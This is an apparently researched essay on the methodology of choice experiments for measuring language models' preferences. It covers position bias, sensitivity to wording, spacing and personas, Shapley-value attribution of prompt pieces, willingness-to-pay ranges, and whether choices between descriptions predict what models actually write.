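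The paper's alternative converts the usual test statistic into a measure of evidence that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results. The researcher can stop as soon as this measure reaches 20, which corresponds to the 5% level. With about 500 independent units and a method tuned to that number in advance, an estimate must be roughly three standard errors from zero to reach this threshold, instead of the usual two. The researcher can instead stop when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero. This rule is often better for language models because data are cheap to collect, and with enough data even a trivially small coefficient becomes significant.

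The guarantee holds only if each new unit is independent. A researcher who keeps adding runs of the same 12 tasks still has 12 units and can't use the method to justify stopping. To use the method on a language model, the researcher would need to draw new tasks, wordings or personas at random and count those instead of runs.

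## How wording, order and persona change the estimates

Running the same prompt repeatedly cannot show whether its text affects the answers, so the researcher has to change something in it that should not matter. The order of the options is the easiest to change.

In the chatbot services example, service A has a utility of 1.4 and service B has 1.3, so the respondent picks A 52.5% of the time. Suppose the respondent is a language model with a position bias that adds 1.0 to the utility of whichever service comes first. When A comes first, it leads by 1.1 and the model picks it 75% of the time, but when A comes second, it trails by 0.9 and the model picks it 29% of the time. The average across the two orders is 52.0%, close to the 52.5% without the bias.

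Averaging works badly when the bias is large. The table adds a pair of services that differ only in accuracy, where the accurate one leads by 2.0.

| Bias towards the first option | Picks A: A first, A second | Average | Picks the accurate service: first, second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5%, 52.5% | 52.5% | 88.1%, 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 75.0%, 28.9% | 52.0% | 95.3%, 73.1% | 84.2% |
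| 5 | 99.4%, 0.7% | 50.1% | 99.9%, 4.7% | 52.3% |

With a bias of 5, both averages are close to 50%. The model's preference for accuracy is as strong as before, but a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that it is very weak.

### What a constant for position corrects

A logit can separate the bias from the preferences if it includes a constant *α* for the first position:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})}=\alpha+\beta_1 d_1+\beta_2 d_2+\dots$$

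Here each *d* is the difference in one attribute, first option minus second. In the accuracy pair with a bias of 5, the log-odds of picking the accurate service are 7 when it comes first and −3 when it comes second. Their average is the accuracy coefficient, 2.0, and half their difference is the bias, 5. With an open-weight model, the researcher can do this calculation directly. With sampled answers, it requires a lot of data because the model almost never picks the second option.

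The correction requires showing the accurate service first in some tasks and second in others. If it always came first, the data would show only that the bias and the accuracy coefficient add up to 7.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a milder form of this problem in a study by Takemoto, which had language models choose which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare and estimated how much each attribute of the victims affected the choice. The program that generated the dilemmas did not balance the positions. When the two cases differed in the number of people, for example, the larger group was associated with Case 1 about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to have a strong preference about the number of people. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the cases "(A)" and "(B)", Llama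 2 7B, an old, small model, almost always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its estimated preferences reversed.

A constant for position assumes that the bias is the same in every task, even when each pair is shown in both orders. Suppose a language model gives accuracy a weight of 2.5 in the service shown first and 1.5 in the service shown second. Position then gives the first service an advantage of 1.0 if both services are accurate, 0.5 if one is, and none if neither is. Showing each pair in both orders still yields the correct average weight of 2.0 on the log-odds scale, but an interaction between position and accuracy is needed to describe the bias.

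Position bias that varies between tasks can also distort comparisons. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between texts written by people and texts written by models. When choosing between product descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the items by position if it had written the model's descriptions itself, and 26% if other models had written them. Its own descriptions won 63% of all valid trials, but 83% of the items that it decided the same way in both orders. Averaging over the orders had pulled the result for its own texts towards 50%, which made the preference look weaker than it was.

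*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is most pronounced when the two options are similar in quality. This could happen even if the bias doesn't depend on the attributes. A constant bias of 1.0 can change which option is more likely to be chosen when one leads by 0.1, but not when it leads by 2.0.

### How large order effects are

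Larger and newer models seem to have less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in five languages and found pronounced bias in those with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but much weaker bias in frontier models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Models that reason before answering showed almost none. These results come from multiple-choice and multi-document tasks, many of which presumably have a right answer. Even a weak bias could decide a choice between two equally attractive services, because neither is the right answer.

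The order of the options often affects forced choices. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two candidates for outcomes such as a promotion or a loan. When being chosen was good for the candidate, most models tended to favour the one listed first. In the 27 runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, mostly of older models, models picked the first option between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. Where the data allowed a check, order determined the choice on about 42% of items.

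Swapping the order of two options can change many picks even when the average position bias is zero. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared a system called JEV with language models on political science tasks and gave JEV every pair in both orders. In one study, JEV leaned slightly towards the second statement. In another, it had almost no average lean, so a constant for position would have been close to zero. In both studies, swapping the options changed between 8% and 9% of the picks. Only 1.4% changed when JEV received identical requests twice, so chance explains little of the effect.

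An option's position can also affect the choice separately from its label. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models long lists of up to 160 candidates and found that their picks clustered near the top. A control with reversed numbering suggested that the order mattered more than the numbers. In a survey with two options, the researcher can separate the two effects by swapping the letters without moving the descriptions. The researcher can also offer two identical options, since any preference between them must come from the label, the position or other features of the prompt.

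### Invisible characters and blank lines

Spacing, like the order of options, can change a model's choice even though it should not. Mohammadi took the two flights described earlier (A at $200 and five hours, B at $350 and two hours) and changed only the spacing. Adding four zero-width spaces, which are invisible on the page, raised Muse Glimmer's probability of picking the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making that flight its more likely choice. A fifth brought the probability to exactly 0.5. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of picking the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. These probabilities are exact, so the changes did not come from sampling.

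Mohammadi chose these two cases to show that such changes are possible, and some of his tests used up to 200 blank lines, which no survey would contain. But he also tested 1, 5, 20 and 100 extra line breaks on all 16 flight tasks. For Muse Glimmer and both Gemma models, at least one of these changed the log-odds in every task.

Wording can also shift a model's log-odds without changing which letter it chooses. Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above one in a thousand, however many blank lines the prompt contained, but its log-odds varied over a range of 5.19, compared with 0.37 for Muse Glimmer's reversal. That variation would have changed the results of a regression on Gemma's logit gaps.

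### Dividing the credit for an answer

When several changes happen together, testing them one at a time doesn't show how much each contributes, because the effect of one can depend on the others. Mohammadi's solution is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly produced total. He treats the pieces of a prompt as players and the log-odds of answering "A" as the total. Let *v*(*S*) be the change in log-odds when the set of pieces *S* is present, compared with a reference prompt that has none of them. With *n* pieces, the value of piece *i* is

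$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[v(\text{earlier pieces and } i)-v(\text{earlier pieces})\Big]$$

To find the value of piece *i*, the researcher adds the pieces one at a time, records how much the log-odds change when *i* is added, and averages that change over every possible order. The values of all the pieces add up to the total change in log-odds.

With two pieces, there are only two orders. Mohammadi gives three invented cases:

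| Case | First piece alone | Second piece alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Loss if one is removed from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Each can replace the other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Together they cancel out | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the top row, the pieces might be "costs" and "$200". The first piece added contributes 0 and the second contributes 2, so each averages 1 across the two orders. In the bottom row, a piece adds 2 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero even though it always has an effect. Mohammadi therefore also reports the effect of each piece alone and the effect of removing it from the full prompt.

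### Wording edits next to a price change

In Mohammadi's *edit game*, the players are small changes to a complete question. For flights he used ten, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at", replacing "Flight" with "Option", or adding a blank line. The eleventh player was a change in the price of flight A from $200 to $350, or the reverse in tasks that started at $350. Including or omitting each of the eleven changes gives 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, prompts.

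For Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the 16 flight tasks. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits in three quarters of the tasks. But these totals add up the sizes of ten effects that can point in opposite directions. Individually, the edits were much weaker. Muse Glimmer's median credit was 1.51 for the price change and 0.33 for the strongest edit. For Gemma 4 31B, the medians were 9.42 and 0.59.

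For a choice experiment, it matters more whether an edit changes the effect of an attribute. In the task with the $200 and $350 flights, raising the price of flight A lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. A price coefficient based on this task would therefore be about a quarter smaller with the edited wording.

### Why a small attribute share does not mean weak attributes

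The *word game* divides a single prompt into its words and line breaks, with each price or travel time as one piece. The flight prompt has 49 pieces. The reference prompt has an underscore in place of each word, and the researcher restores the words one by one. There are far too many possible orders to test them all, so Mohammadi sampled 1,000, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per task.

He summarises the result as the *attribute share*, the sum of the absolute Shapley values of the attribute levels divided by the sum for all pieces:

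$$q=\frac{\sum_{\text{attribute levels}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{\text{all pieces}}|\phi_i|}$$

Across the 16 flight tasks, the median share was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer, 19.1% for Qwen 3.8 27B, 26.3% for Gemma 4 12B and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. Most of the credit went to the question, the labels and the answer instruction.

These percentages sound damning, but they don't show that prices and travel times have little effect in the prompt as a researcher would write it. A Shapley value averages over prompts in which many of the other words are underscores, and "$200" means little among underscores. For Muse Glimmer and the same two flights, here are the values next to what each piece contributes to the complete prompt:

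| Piece | Shapley value | Contribution to the complete prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (flight A) | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "or" in the answer instruction | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| "B." in the answer instruction | −1.30 | −2.00 |

Positive numbers favour flight A. By Shapley value, the final "B." counts for more than all four attribute levels together, but in the complete prompt it contributes less than the two-hour travel time. The $350 price has a slightly negative Shapley value, although in the complete prompt it clearly pushes the model towards the cheaper flight, as it should.

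The share of credit that goes to the four attribute levels also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. For Qwen, it rose from 19.1% with 49 pieces to 40.8% with ten phrases, and to 64.7% when everything except the four levels counted as one piece. If all 49 pieces got equal credit, the four levels would get 8.2%, so Muse Glimmer's median of 8.6% is partly due to how few of the pieces are attribute levels.

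The models did better on a direct check. In ten of the flight tasks, one flight dominated the other, and all four models gave the better flight a probability above 0.9 every time.

The answer instruction is also the same in every task of a survey. If it shifts the model towards B by a fixed amount, the constant captures this shift and the attribute coefficients stay the same. The instruction distorts the coefficients only if it changes how strongly the model responds to price or travel time, which the attribute share does not measure.

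### One word in 1,024 wordings

Sellers write "only $200" to make a price seem small. When Mohammadi added "only" to the price of the cheaper flight, Muse Glimmer's probability of picking it rose from 0.438 to 0.531. The four invisible characters had exactly the same effect, so the increase may not be a framing effect.

He then repeated the test in all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. Adding "only" lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 429 of them, left it unchanged in 248 and raised it in 347. The average effect was close to zero. Muse Glimmer's log-odds mostly move in steps of 1/16, so in some of the unchanged cases the effect may have been too small to register. Adding "only" had no measurable effect when "is priced at" replaced "costs" and there were no other edits.

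The same test also found an effect that persisted across rewordings. For Gemma 4 31B, the word "only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings, and in 1,005 when the two flights swapped places. For Gemma 4 12B, the counts were 994 and 1,009. A seller would want the opposite effect, but this one is too consistent to dismiss as noise, at least for this pair of flights. Testing many wordings can therefore identify effects that don't depend on one phrase, as well as expose false findings.

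*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a study of maths comparisons in which words such as "more" or "less" biased models' answers towards those words, even when the questions were logically equivalent. A survey that asks which service is "more" suitable could therefore produce different preference estimates from one that asks which is "less" suitable.

### Personas

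Mohammadi also put three personas (descriptions of the respondent) before the flight questions. Given the $200 and $350 flights, Gemma 4 12B picked the cheaper one with probability 0.915 without a persona and 0.562 after the sentence "You are a consumer," which gives no information about income or taste. A description of a budget-conscious consumer raised the probability to almost 1.

Shapley credit understates the personas' influence. "You are a consumer" received only 1% of the credit in this prompt, because a persona mostly changes how the model responds to everything else. For every model, the median attribute share was higher with each persona than without one. For Gemma 4 12B, it rose from 26.3% to as much as 40.8%.

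Even a harmless-looking introduction such as "You are a consumer" changes whose preference the experiment measures, so researchers studying the model's own choices should test it in a separate condition.

### Willingness to pay across wordings

Most of these effects concern single answers, but a choice experiment combines many answers into coefficients. Mohammadi's appendix tests how much the combined result varies. For each wording, he regressed the log-odds from all 16 flight tasks on the differences in price and travel time, with a constant, and calculated willingness to pay for each hour saved:

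| Model | Original wording | Range over 64 formats | Range over 1,024 wordings and formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $55 | $52–$60 | $50–$65 |
| Muse Glimmer | $61 | $55–$86 | $47–$86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $51 | $49–$55 | $44–$57 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $51 | $46–$55 | $45–$60 |

For three of the models, the highest estimate is about 30% above the lowest. Muse Glimmer's estimates vary by a factor of 1.8 for flights, 2.6 for hotels and 2.8 for smartphones. In 185 of the 2,048 smartphone wordings, its price coefficient was not clearly negative, so Mohammadi did not report willingness to pay for those wordings.

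These figures help to explain why answers to the two-flight example change so easily. The faster flight saves three hours for $150, or $50 an hour, which is close to what the models seem willing to pay, so a small change to the prompt can change the answer. The sentence "You are a consumer" cut Gemma 4 12B's probability of picking the cheaper flight by 35 percentage points, but raised the model's willingness to pay only from $51 to $52 an hour. The budget-conscious persona halved it to $25, as a researcher would expect from a meaningful change.

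The appendix supports choice experiments more strongly than the paper's title suggests. But its tasks are simple, with two attributes at two levels each, and most of the flight tasks have an obvious answer. Estimates from longer descriptions may be less stable. In the hotel-room study, for example, three paraphrases were enough to turn some of Llama's values negative.

### What the model assumes about things left unstated

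Even if every paraphrase gave the same result, a price coefficient could be hard to interpret. Gui and Toubia (2023) point out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing a price may change what the model assumes about things the prompt doesn't mention. For example, if the prompt doesn't say what a simulated shopper paid last month, the model may base its guess on the current price. In an experiment with people, randomly assigned prices cannot affect what a shopper paid last month.

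They tested this on GPT-4o mini, now an old model, with 40 grocery products priced from zero to twice the usual amount. The prompt stated the current price and asked the model to fill in a missing detail. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until expiry. These things often go together in real shops, but an experiment is supposed to change only the current price.

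Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy the product, and asked 1,000 people similar questions. The people bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first increased and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded.

The chatbot survey could have the same problem. Suppose a model's true price coefficient is −0.03 per dollar, but it assumes that expensive services are also more reliable, which adds 0.01 per dollar. The estimated coefficient is then −0.02, and the estimated willingness to pay for accuracy is $100 instead of the $67 it would be if the model held reliability fixed. Because both services appear in the same prompt, an assumption that applies equally to both, such as one about the user's income, cancels out of the comparison, but an assumption about the quality of each service doesn't.

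Gui and Toubia supplied some of the missing details by adding demographic information about the shopper, which improved the results but didn't eliminate the problem. Adding more details can also distort the results, because a model that reads a competitor's price will take it into account even where a real shopper would not have thought of it. They recommend telling the model how the experiment works, which they call *unblinding*, and report that it improved the results for every model they tested.

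In the chatbot survey, the prompt could explain that the researcher set the fees at random and that they don't reflect quality. But people also infer quality from price, so if the aim is to learn how a model reacts to ordinary product descriptions, the survey should leave room for that inference. Knowing about the experiment might also change the model's answers, which is one reason researchers usually don't inform human respondents. Running the survey with and without the explanation would show how much the price coefficient depends on the model's assumptions about quality.

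### Replies to the audit

People also respond to order and framing, and researchers still use choice experiments on them. So a position bias, or a reaction to the word "only", doesn't prove that a model has no preferences. But models also react to changes that barely affect people's answers. Oh and Demberg cite earlier research in which typos changed models' answers to survey questions.

It is also unclear how far Mohammadi's results apply to the chatbots most people use. His four models have between 12 and 31 billion parameters, all below the size at which *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found position bias to weaken. They answered with a single letter and little or no reasoning. Larger or reasoning models may well be more stable, but the evidence for that concerns position and may not extend to wording. Mohammadi explains how to apply the audit to closed and reasoning models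 by sampling many answers to each prompt, but this would cost much more.

Larger models can have this problem too. Oh and Demberg gave Llama 3.1 70B, a larger but older model, the same moral dilemmas in 16 versions of the prompt. It gave the same answer in all 16 for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The temperature was 0.6, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

Changing the prompt affected the answers much less when the preference was strong. Oh and Demberg also compared the original prompt with two altered versions at a time, using dilemmas that differed in only one attribute. Llama's three answers disagreed in 16% of cases on average when the choice was between people and pets, and in 70% when it was between men and women, close to the 75% expected from three coin tosses. The model seems to have had a fairly stable preference for saving people over pets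 and hardly any preference about gender, a difference that a choice experiment should be able to detect.

### Designing a survey around these effects

A researcher who shows every pair in both orders and includes a constant for position in the logit can add interactions between position and the attributes to check whether position bias is the same for all tasks. Reporting how often the pick changes with the order is also useful, since the average bias can be zero even when many picks change.

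Wording needs to be varied in the same way, using a set of paraphrases, preferably written by several people. Combining small edits, as Mohammadi did, produces many versions with little effort, but they all stay close to the original.

The researcher should fix this set before seeing any answers. Otherwise they can easily keep the wording that gives the result they hoped for, which Mohammadi calls *prompt hacking*. He recommends a written plan that lists each change and classifies it as a rewording or a change of meaning. The two can be hard to tell apart. He left out "would you choose" as a replacement for "do you prefer" because some would argue that it asks a different question. In a survey of a model's own preferences, replacing "better for autonomous driving" with "better for you" changes the meaning. When Oh and Demberg made this replacement, it altered 14% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers.

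To measure how much the wording matters, the researcher can estimate the coefficients separately for each paraphrase. Part of the variation between these estimates is sampling error. Suppose 20 paraphrases give empathy coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation due to wording is about

$$\sqrt{0.5^2-0.3^2}=0.4$$

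With 60 pairs in both orders, the 20 paraphrases take 2,400 prompts, or slightly more than a single edit game for one flight task.

The report should then give each coefficient's average and range across paraphrases, and the number of paraphrases in which each conclusion holds. If empathy has a larger coefficient than speed in 12 of 20 paraphrases and a smaller one in the other eight, the survey has not established which the model values more.

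## Whether choices between descriptions predict a model's responses

A coefficient could be the same in every paraphrase of a survey and still describe only how a model picks between short descriptions such as "high accuracy, no empathy". Chatbot users see the model's responses, not these descriptions.

### Three things called a preference

Researchers have called the results of three different measurements a preference. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, and a researcher wants to know how much a model favours empathy in the reply. The researcher could ask the model to choose between two descriptions, "accurate, no empathy" and "inaccurate, empathetic", or between two complete replies that differ in the same way. The researcher could also give the model the user's question and measure how accurate and empathetic its own reply is.

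A model's choices between descriptions, its choices between complete replies, and the replies it writes can all differ. A description names each attribute and usually gives away which level is better, so a model can pick "empathetic" as the approved answer even if sympathy in an actual reply has no effect on its choices. In a complete reply, an attribute can affect the choice only if the model detects it. If the model hasn't learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, it will judge a reply that leaves this out to be just as accurate as one that mentions it. When the model writes, it has no finished replies to compare, and its training may have made long, sympathetic openings likely even if it would choose the shorter of two finished replies.

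The usual terms for these differences, *stated* and *revealed* preferences, are confusing because papers define them differently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a stated preference as a principle that a model expresses in answer to a general question, and a revealed preference as the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. By that definition, a choice experiment measures revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call a preference stated if the model doesn't face the consequences of its choice, so by their definition the same experiment measures only stated preferences. They cite Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between the values that models state and the actions they take.

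### Choosing between full texts

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested in *AI–AI bias* whether a description affects models' choices when the item described stays the same. GPT-4 reduced sellers' descriptions of 109 products from an online shop to lists of features, without the advertising language, and models wrote new descriptions from these lists. Five models, all old by now, then compared the seller's description of each product with a model's, once in each order, and chose which product to recommend. Laurito and colleagues did the same with the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and the plots of 250 films. For comparison, 13 research assistants (six for each type of text) chose between the texts without knowing who had written them.

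This table shows how often each group picked the item with the model-written text:

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Both descriptions in each pair were of the same product, so a logit based on the product's attributes would predict 50%. A share of 89% corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.1 for GPT-4's authorship, slightly larger than the coefficient for accuracy in the running example. An attribute list that leaves out the style of the text would miss this effect.

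Laurito and colleagues treat the human percentages as an upper limit on how much a real difference in quality could explain. They call this limit preliminary, and it is rough because there were only six human assistants per type of text. The assistants could also say they had no preference, whereas the models had to recommend one item. The gap for products is large, so I expect it would remain with a bigger panel, but the gaps for papers and films might not.

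The comparison also doesn't show which features of the text the models responded to. They may have responded to length, because the model-written abstracts were two or three times as long as the originals until the researchers told the models to limit their length.

Researchers can find which features matter by regressing a model's picks on measured properties of the options. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) does this for names and numbers, using properties such as length, position and whether a name starts with a vowel. It warns that when two properties are correlated, a regression may attribute some of one's effect to the other. An orthogonal design avoids this in a choice experiment, but in ordinary replies longer texts usually contain more facts, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the number of facts.

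In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) use a language model to find properties that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, rather than fixing the list in advance. A statistical model then relates those properties to the choices of people, model judges and reward models (models trained to score responses). This can uncover properties that no researcher thought of. But properties found by looking at past choices tend to fit those choices, so they should be tested on whether they predict new ones.

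Someone also has to measure the properties. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let models choose which question to answer, and labelled the questions on 15 features, including how likely the user was to find an honest answer unwelcome. A "high" label on that feature had an effect of −310 Elo points, a unit from chess ratings in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A model would pick such a question over an otherwise identical one at the reference level about 14% of the time.

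However, the models supplied the labels themselves and often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Effects based on each model's own labels correlated at only 0.64 with effects based on the majority's labels. A survey with descriptions hides this problem because the researcher supplies the label "high accuracy", so the model doesn't have to judge anything.

Even with perfect labels, one set of coefficients may be too simple to describe a model's preferences, because it ranks all options in a single order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares items such as jokes, presented in random order with four versions of the instructions, and reports that multiple orderings predict preferences better than one. A single set of coefficients would miss whatever the additional orderings capture.

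### What models write

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared how models judge texts with how they write them. In the judging task, a model picked the better of two existing summaries of a Reddit post. In the writing task, it wrote summaries that should earn scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the higher-scoring summary in each pair as the preferred one. For each feature, such as length, they calculated

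$$\text{factor score}=\frac{C-D}{C+D+T}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs in which the preferred text has more of the feature, *D* is the number in which it has less, and *T* is the number of ties. They then ranked the features by their scores and compared each model's ranking with that of human judges, using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | *τ* with people when judging | *τ* with people when writing |
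|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.822 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.778 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.733 | 0.111 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.244 | 0.200 |

These values fit a ranking of ten features, which form 45 pairs. When judging, GPT-4o put 41 of the pairs in the same order as people did. When writing, it matched people on 26, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

Length accounts for much of the difference. Its factor score in GPT-4o's writing was 0.978, so the summary meant to score higher was nearly always the longer one. People cared most about whether a summary kept the post's intent (0.596) and matched its formality (0.594). They slightly disliked words that weren't in the post (−0.167), but GPT-4o used more of them in the summaries meant to score higher (0.472).

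Asking a model for a summary worth 2 out of 5 is an odd way to measure how it writes. Oh and colleagues also asked for summaries without specifying a score, and these most resembled the ones written to score 5, so the models' ordinary summaries were probably long too. The full ranking of features is less certain to carry over, because it depends on how the model makes summaries worse as well as better. The judging and writing tasks also used different texts, and a feature that hardly varies among the existing summaries can't have much influence on the judging. Still, these problems would have to be severe to explain a drop from 0.822 to 0.156.

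In another experiment, GPT-4o compared two draft summaries and explained which was better, and a model then used the explanation to write an improved version. When GPT-4o was also the writer, the improvements matched the human ranking with a *τ* of 0.45. Without the explanation, *τ* was −0.07 when GPT-4o saw both drafts and −0.29 when it revised each draft separately. This suggests that part of the gap exists because models don't normally compare and criticise drafts before they answer. The models in this study are from 2024, and current models that reason before answering may have a smaller gap.

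Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found a link between what models write freely and what they choose. They let models write about anything, then created 20 "leisure" questions whose ideal answers would resemble that writing. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine categories of real questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. However, a model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the Quora questions. Given the results of Laurito and colleagues, some of the preference may be for the way a model phrases a question. A simple way to check this would be to have the same model rewrite the Quora questions.

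### Agreement with people

Researchers can also validate a model's coefficients by comparing them with people's. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied at random in income, age at death and other details. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choices and a random person's was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The correlation between two people's choices was 0.22.

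GPT-5.4 could agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority's choice, without sharing their preferences. Suppose 80% of people prefer life A to life B. Two random people then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a program that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time, even though it has no preference between the lives. Abdel Haq and colleagues make a similar point, and claim only that GPT-5.4's choices are informative about people. They estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned.

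Their results also show that agreement depends on what the researcher compares. Reasoning improved the prediction of individual choices but made the trade-offs less human:

| Value relative to income | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 45% above people's | 127% above |
| Hardship at work | about 30% below | 75% above |

These percentages follow from the published coefficients. The direct answers also had an order effect about five times as large as people's and in the opposite direction.

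Brand and colleagues obtained similarly mixed results from consumer products. In their pilot, an early GPT model's answers implied a willingness to pay $3.40 for fluoride in toothpaste, close to the $3.27 that other researchers had found for people. In the later surveys, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied a negative willingness to pay for the MacBook brand, which people valued, and a willingness to pay for a built-in laptop projector that was almost three times as high as people's. For pancake-flavoured toothpaste, its willingness to pay had the opposite sign to people's. Training the model on people's answers about ordinary toothpaste brought its answers closer to theirs, even on new flavours, but similar training didn't help with a different product category. Training can therefore increase a model's agreement with people and make it better at forecasting their choices, but this isn't good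 evidence that the model has acquired its own preferences about toothpaste.

The match also depends on what information the prompt includes about the person. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested how well four language models predicted the heating choices of 561 people in the UK. Each task had three options, such as a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, so guessing would be right a third of the time. A mixed logit got 60% right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 47% without personal information and 77% when the prompt included the person's five earlier choices. The three other language models never exceeded 51%.

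The 77% is impressive, but the comparison with the mixed logit is fair only if the logit also used those five choices. A rule that repeats whatever the person picked most often would also be a useful baseline, because someone who has picked the heat pump five times will probably pick it again. GPT-4's accuracy also depended on examples in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues. It predicted a synthetic patient's choices between two cancer treatments with 53% accuracy from five of the patient's earlier answers, and with about 70% accuracy from 28.

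These results don't show what a model prefers. A model could match people's choices because it predicts them well, and could differ because it predicts them badly or has different preferences. In the heating study, the models picked gas boilers less often than people did. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar suggest that training pushes models towards socially desirable answers. The models may have overestimated how much people favour green options, or favoured those options themselves, and the choices would look the same in both cases.

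A researcher can test for imitation more directly by changing how the prompt describes people's preferences. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and tells GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B that people treat them differently. In one version, the only evidence is that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so this doesn't show which currency people like. A model that then favoured Tanas would be copying a pattern in the prompt. In a survey about responses, some prompts could state that patients value empathy most and others that they value accuracy most. If the coefficients meant to measure the model's own preferences change to match these statements, they probably include a prediction of what people want.

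### A sequence of tests

After estimating coefficients from descriptions, a researcher could check whether they measure what a model favours in responses by running three tests:

| Test | Result that counts as failure | Claim that the failure refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new choices between descriptions | The logit predicts no better than the order of the options or a simple rule | These coefficients explain how the model picks between descriptions |
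| Predict choices between edited replies | The model favours accuracy in descriptions but not in replies whose errors it can identify | The coefficients apply to responses and not just to labels |
| Predict differences in the models' own replies | Models that give empathy more weight don't write more empathetic replies | The choices predict what a model writes |

For the first test, a useful benchmark is how well presentation order alone predicts a model's choices. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) compares this benchmark with a logit fitted to a model's choices between simulated ways of running an emergency department. If a model picks the first option 75% of the time, a logit that is right in 76% of tasks has learned very little about the attributes.

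For the second test, the researcher could take one reply to the ibuprofen question and produce versions with a wrong dose, with two sympathetic sentences, or with both. Sympathetic sentences also make the reply longer, so a control version needs two neutral sentences of the same length. The same person or model should write all the versions so that a preference for model-written text doesn't affect the comparison. The researcher should also ask the model being tested, in a separate conversation, whether each reply contains an error. If it misses the wrong dose, the test hasn't measured its preference for accuracy.

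The coefficients can't predict the exact percentages in this test, since nobody knows how a wrong dose compares with "low accuracy" in a description. Comparing two models avoids the problem. Suppose model M has coefficients of 2.0 for accuracy and 1.0 for empathy, and model N has 1.0 for both. Let the wrong dose count *a* times as much as the difference between "high" and "low" accuracy, and the sympathetic sentences *e* times as much as the label "empathy":

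| | Effect of correcting the dose | Effect of adding sympathy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 2.0*a* | 1.0*e* | 2*a*/*e* |
| Model N | 1.0*a* | 1.0*e* | *a*/*e* |

M's ratio is twice N's for any values of *a* and *e*, provided both models perceive the edits in the same way. If the ratios turn out to be equal, or N's is higher, the difference between the models in the first survey doesn't extend to actual replies.

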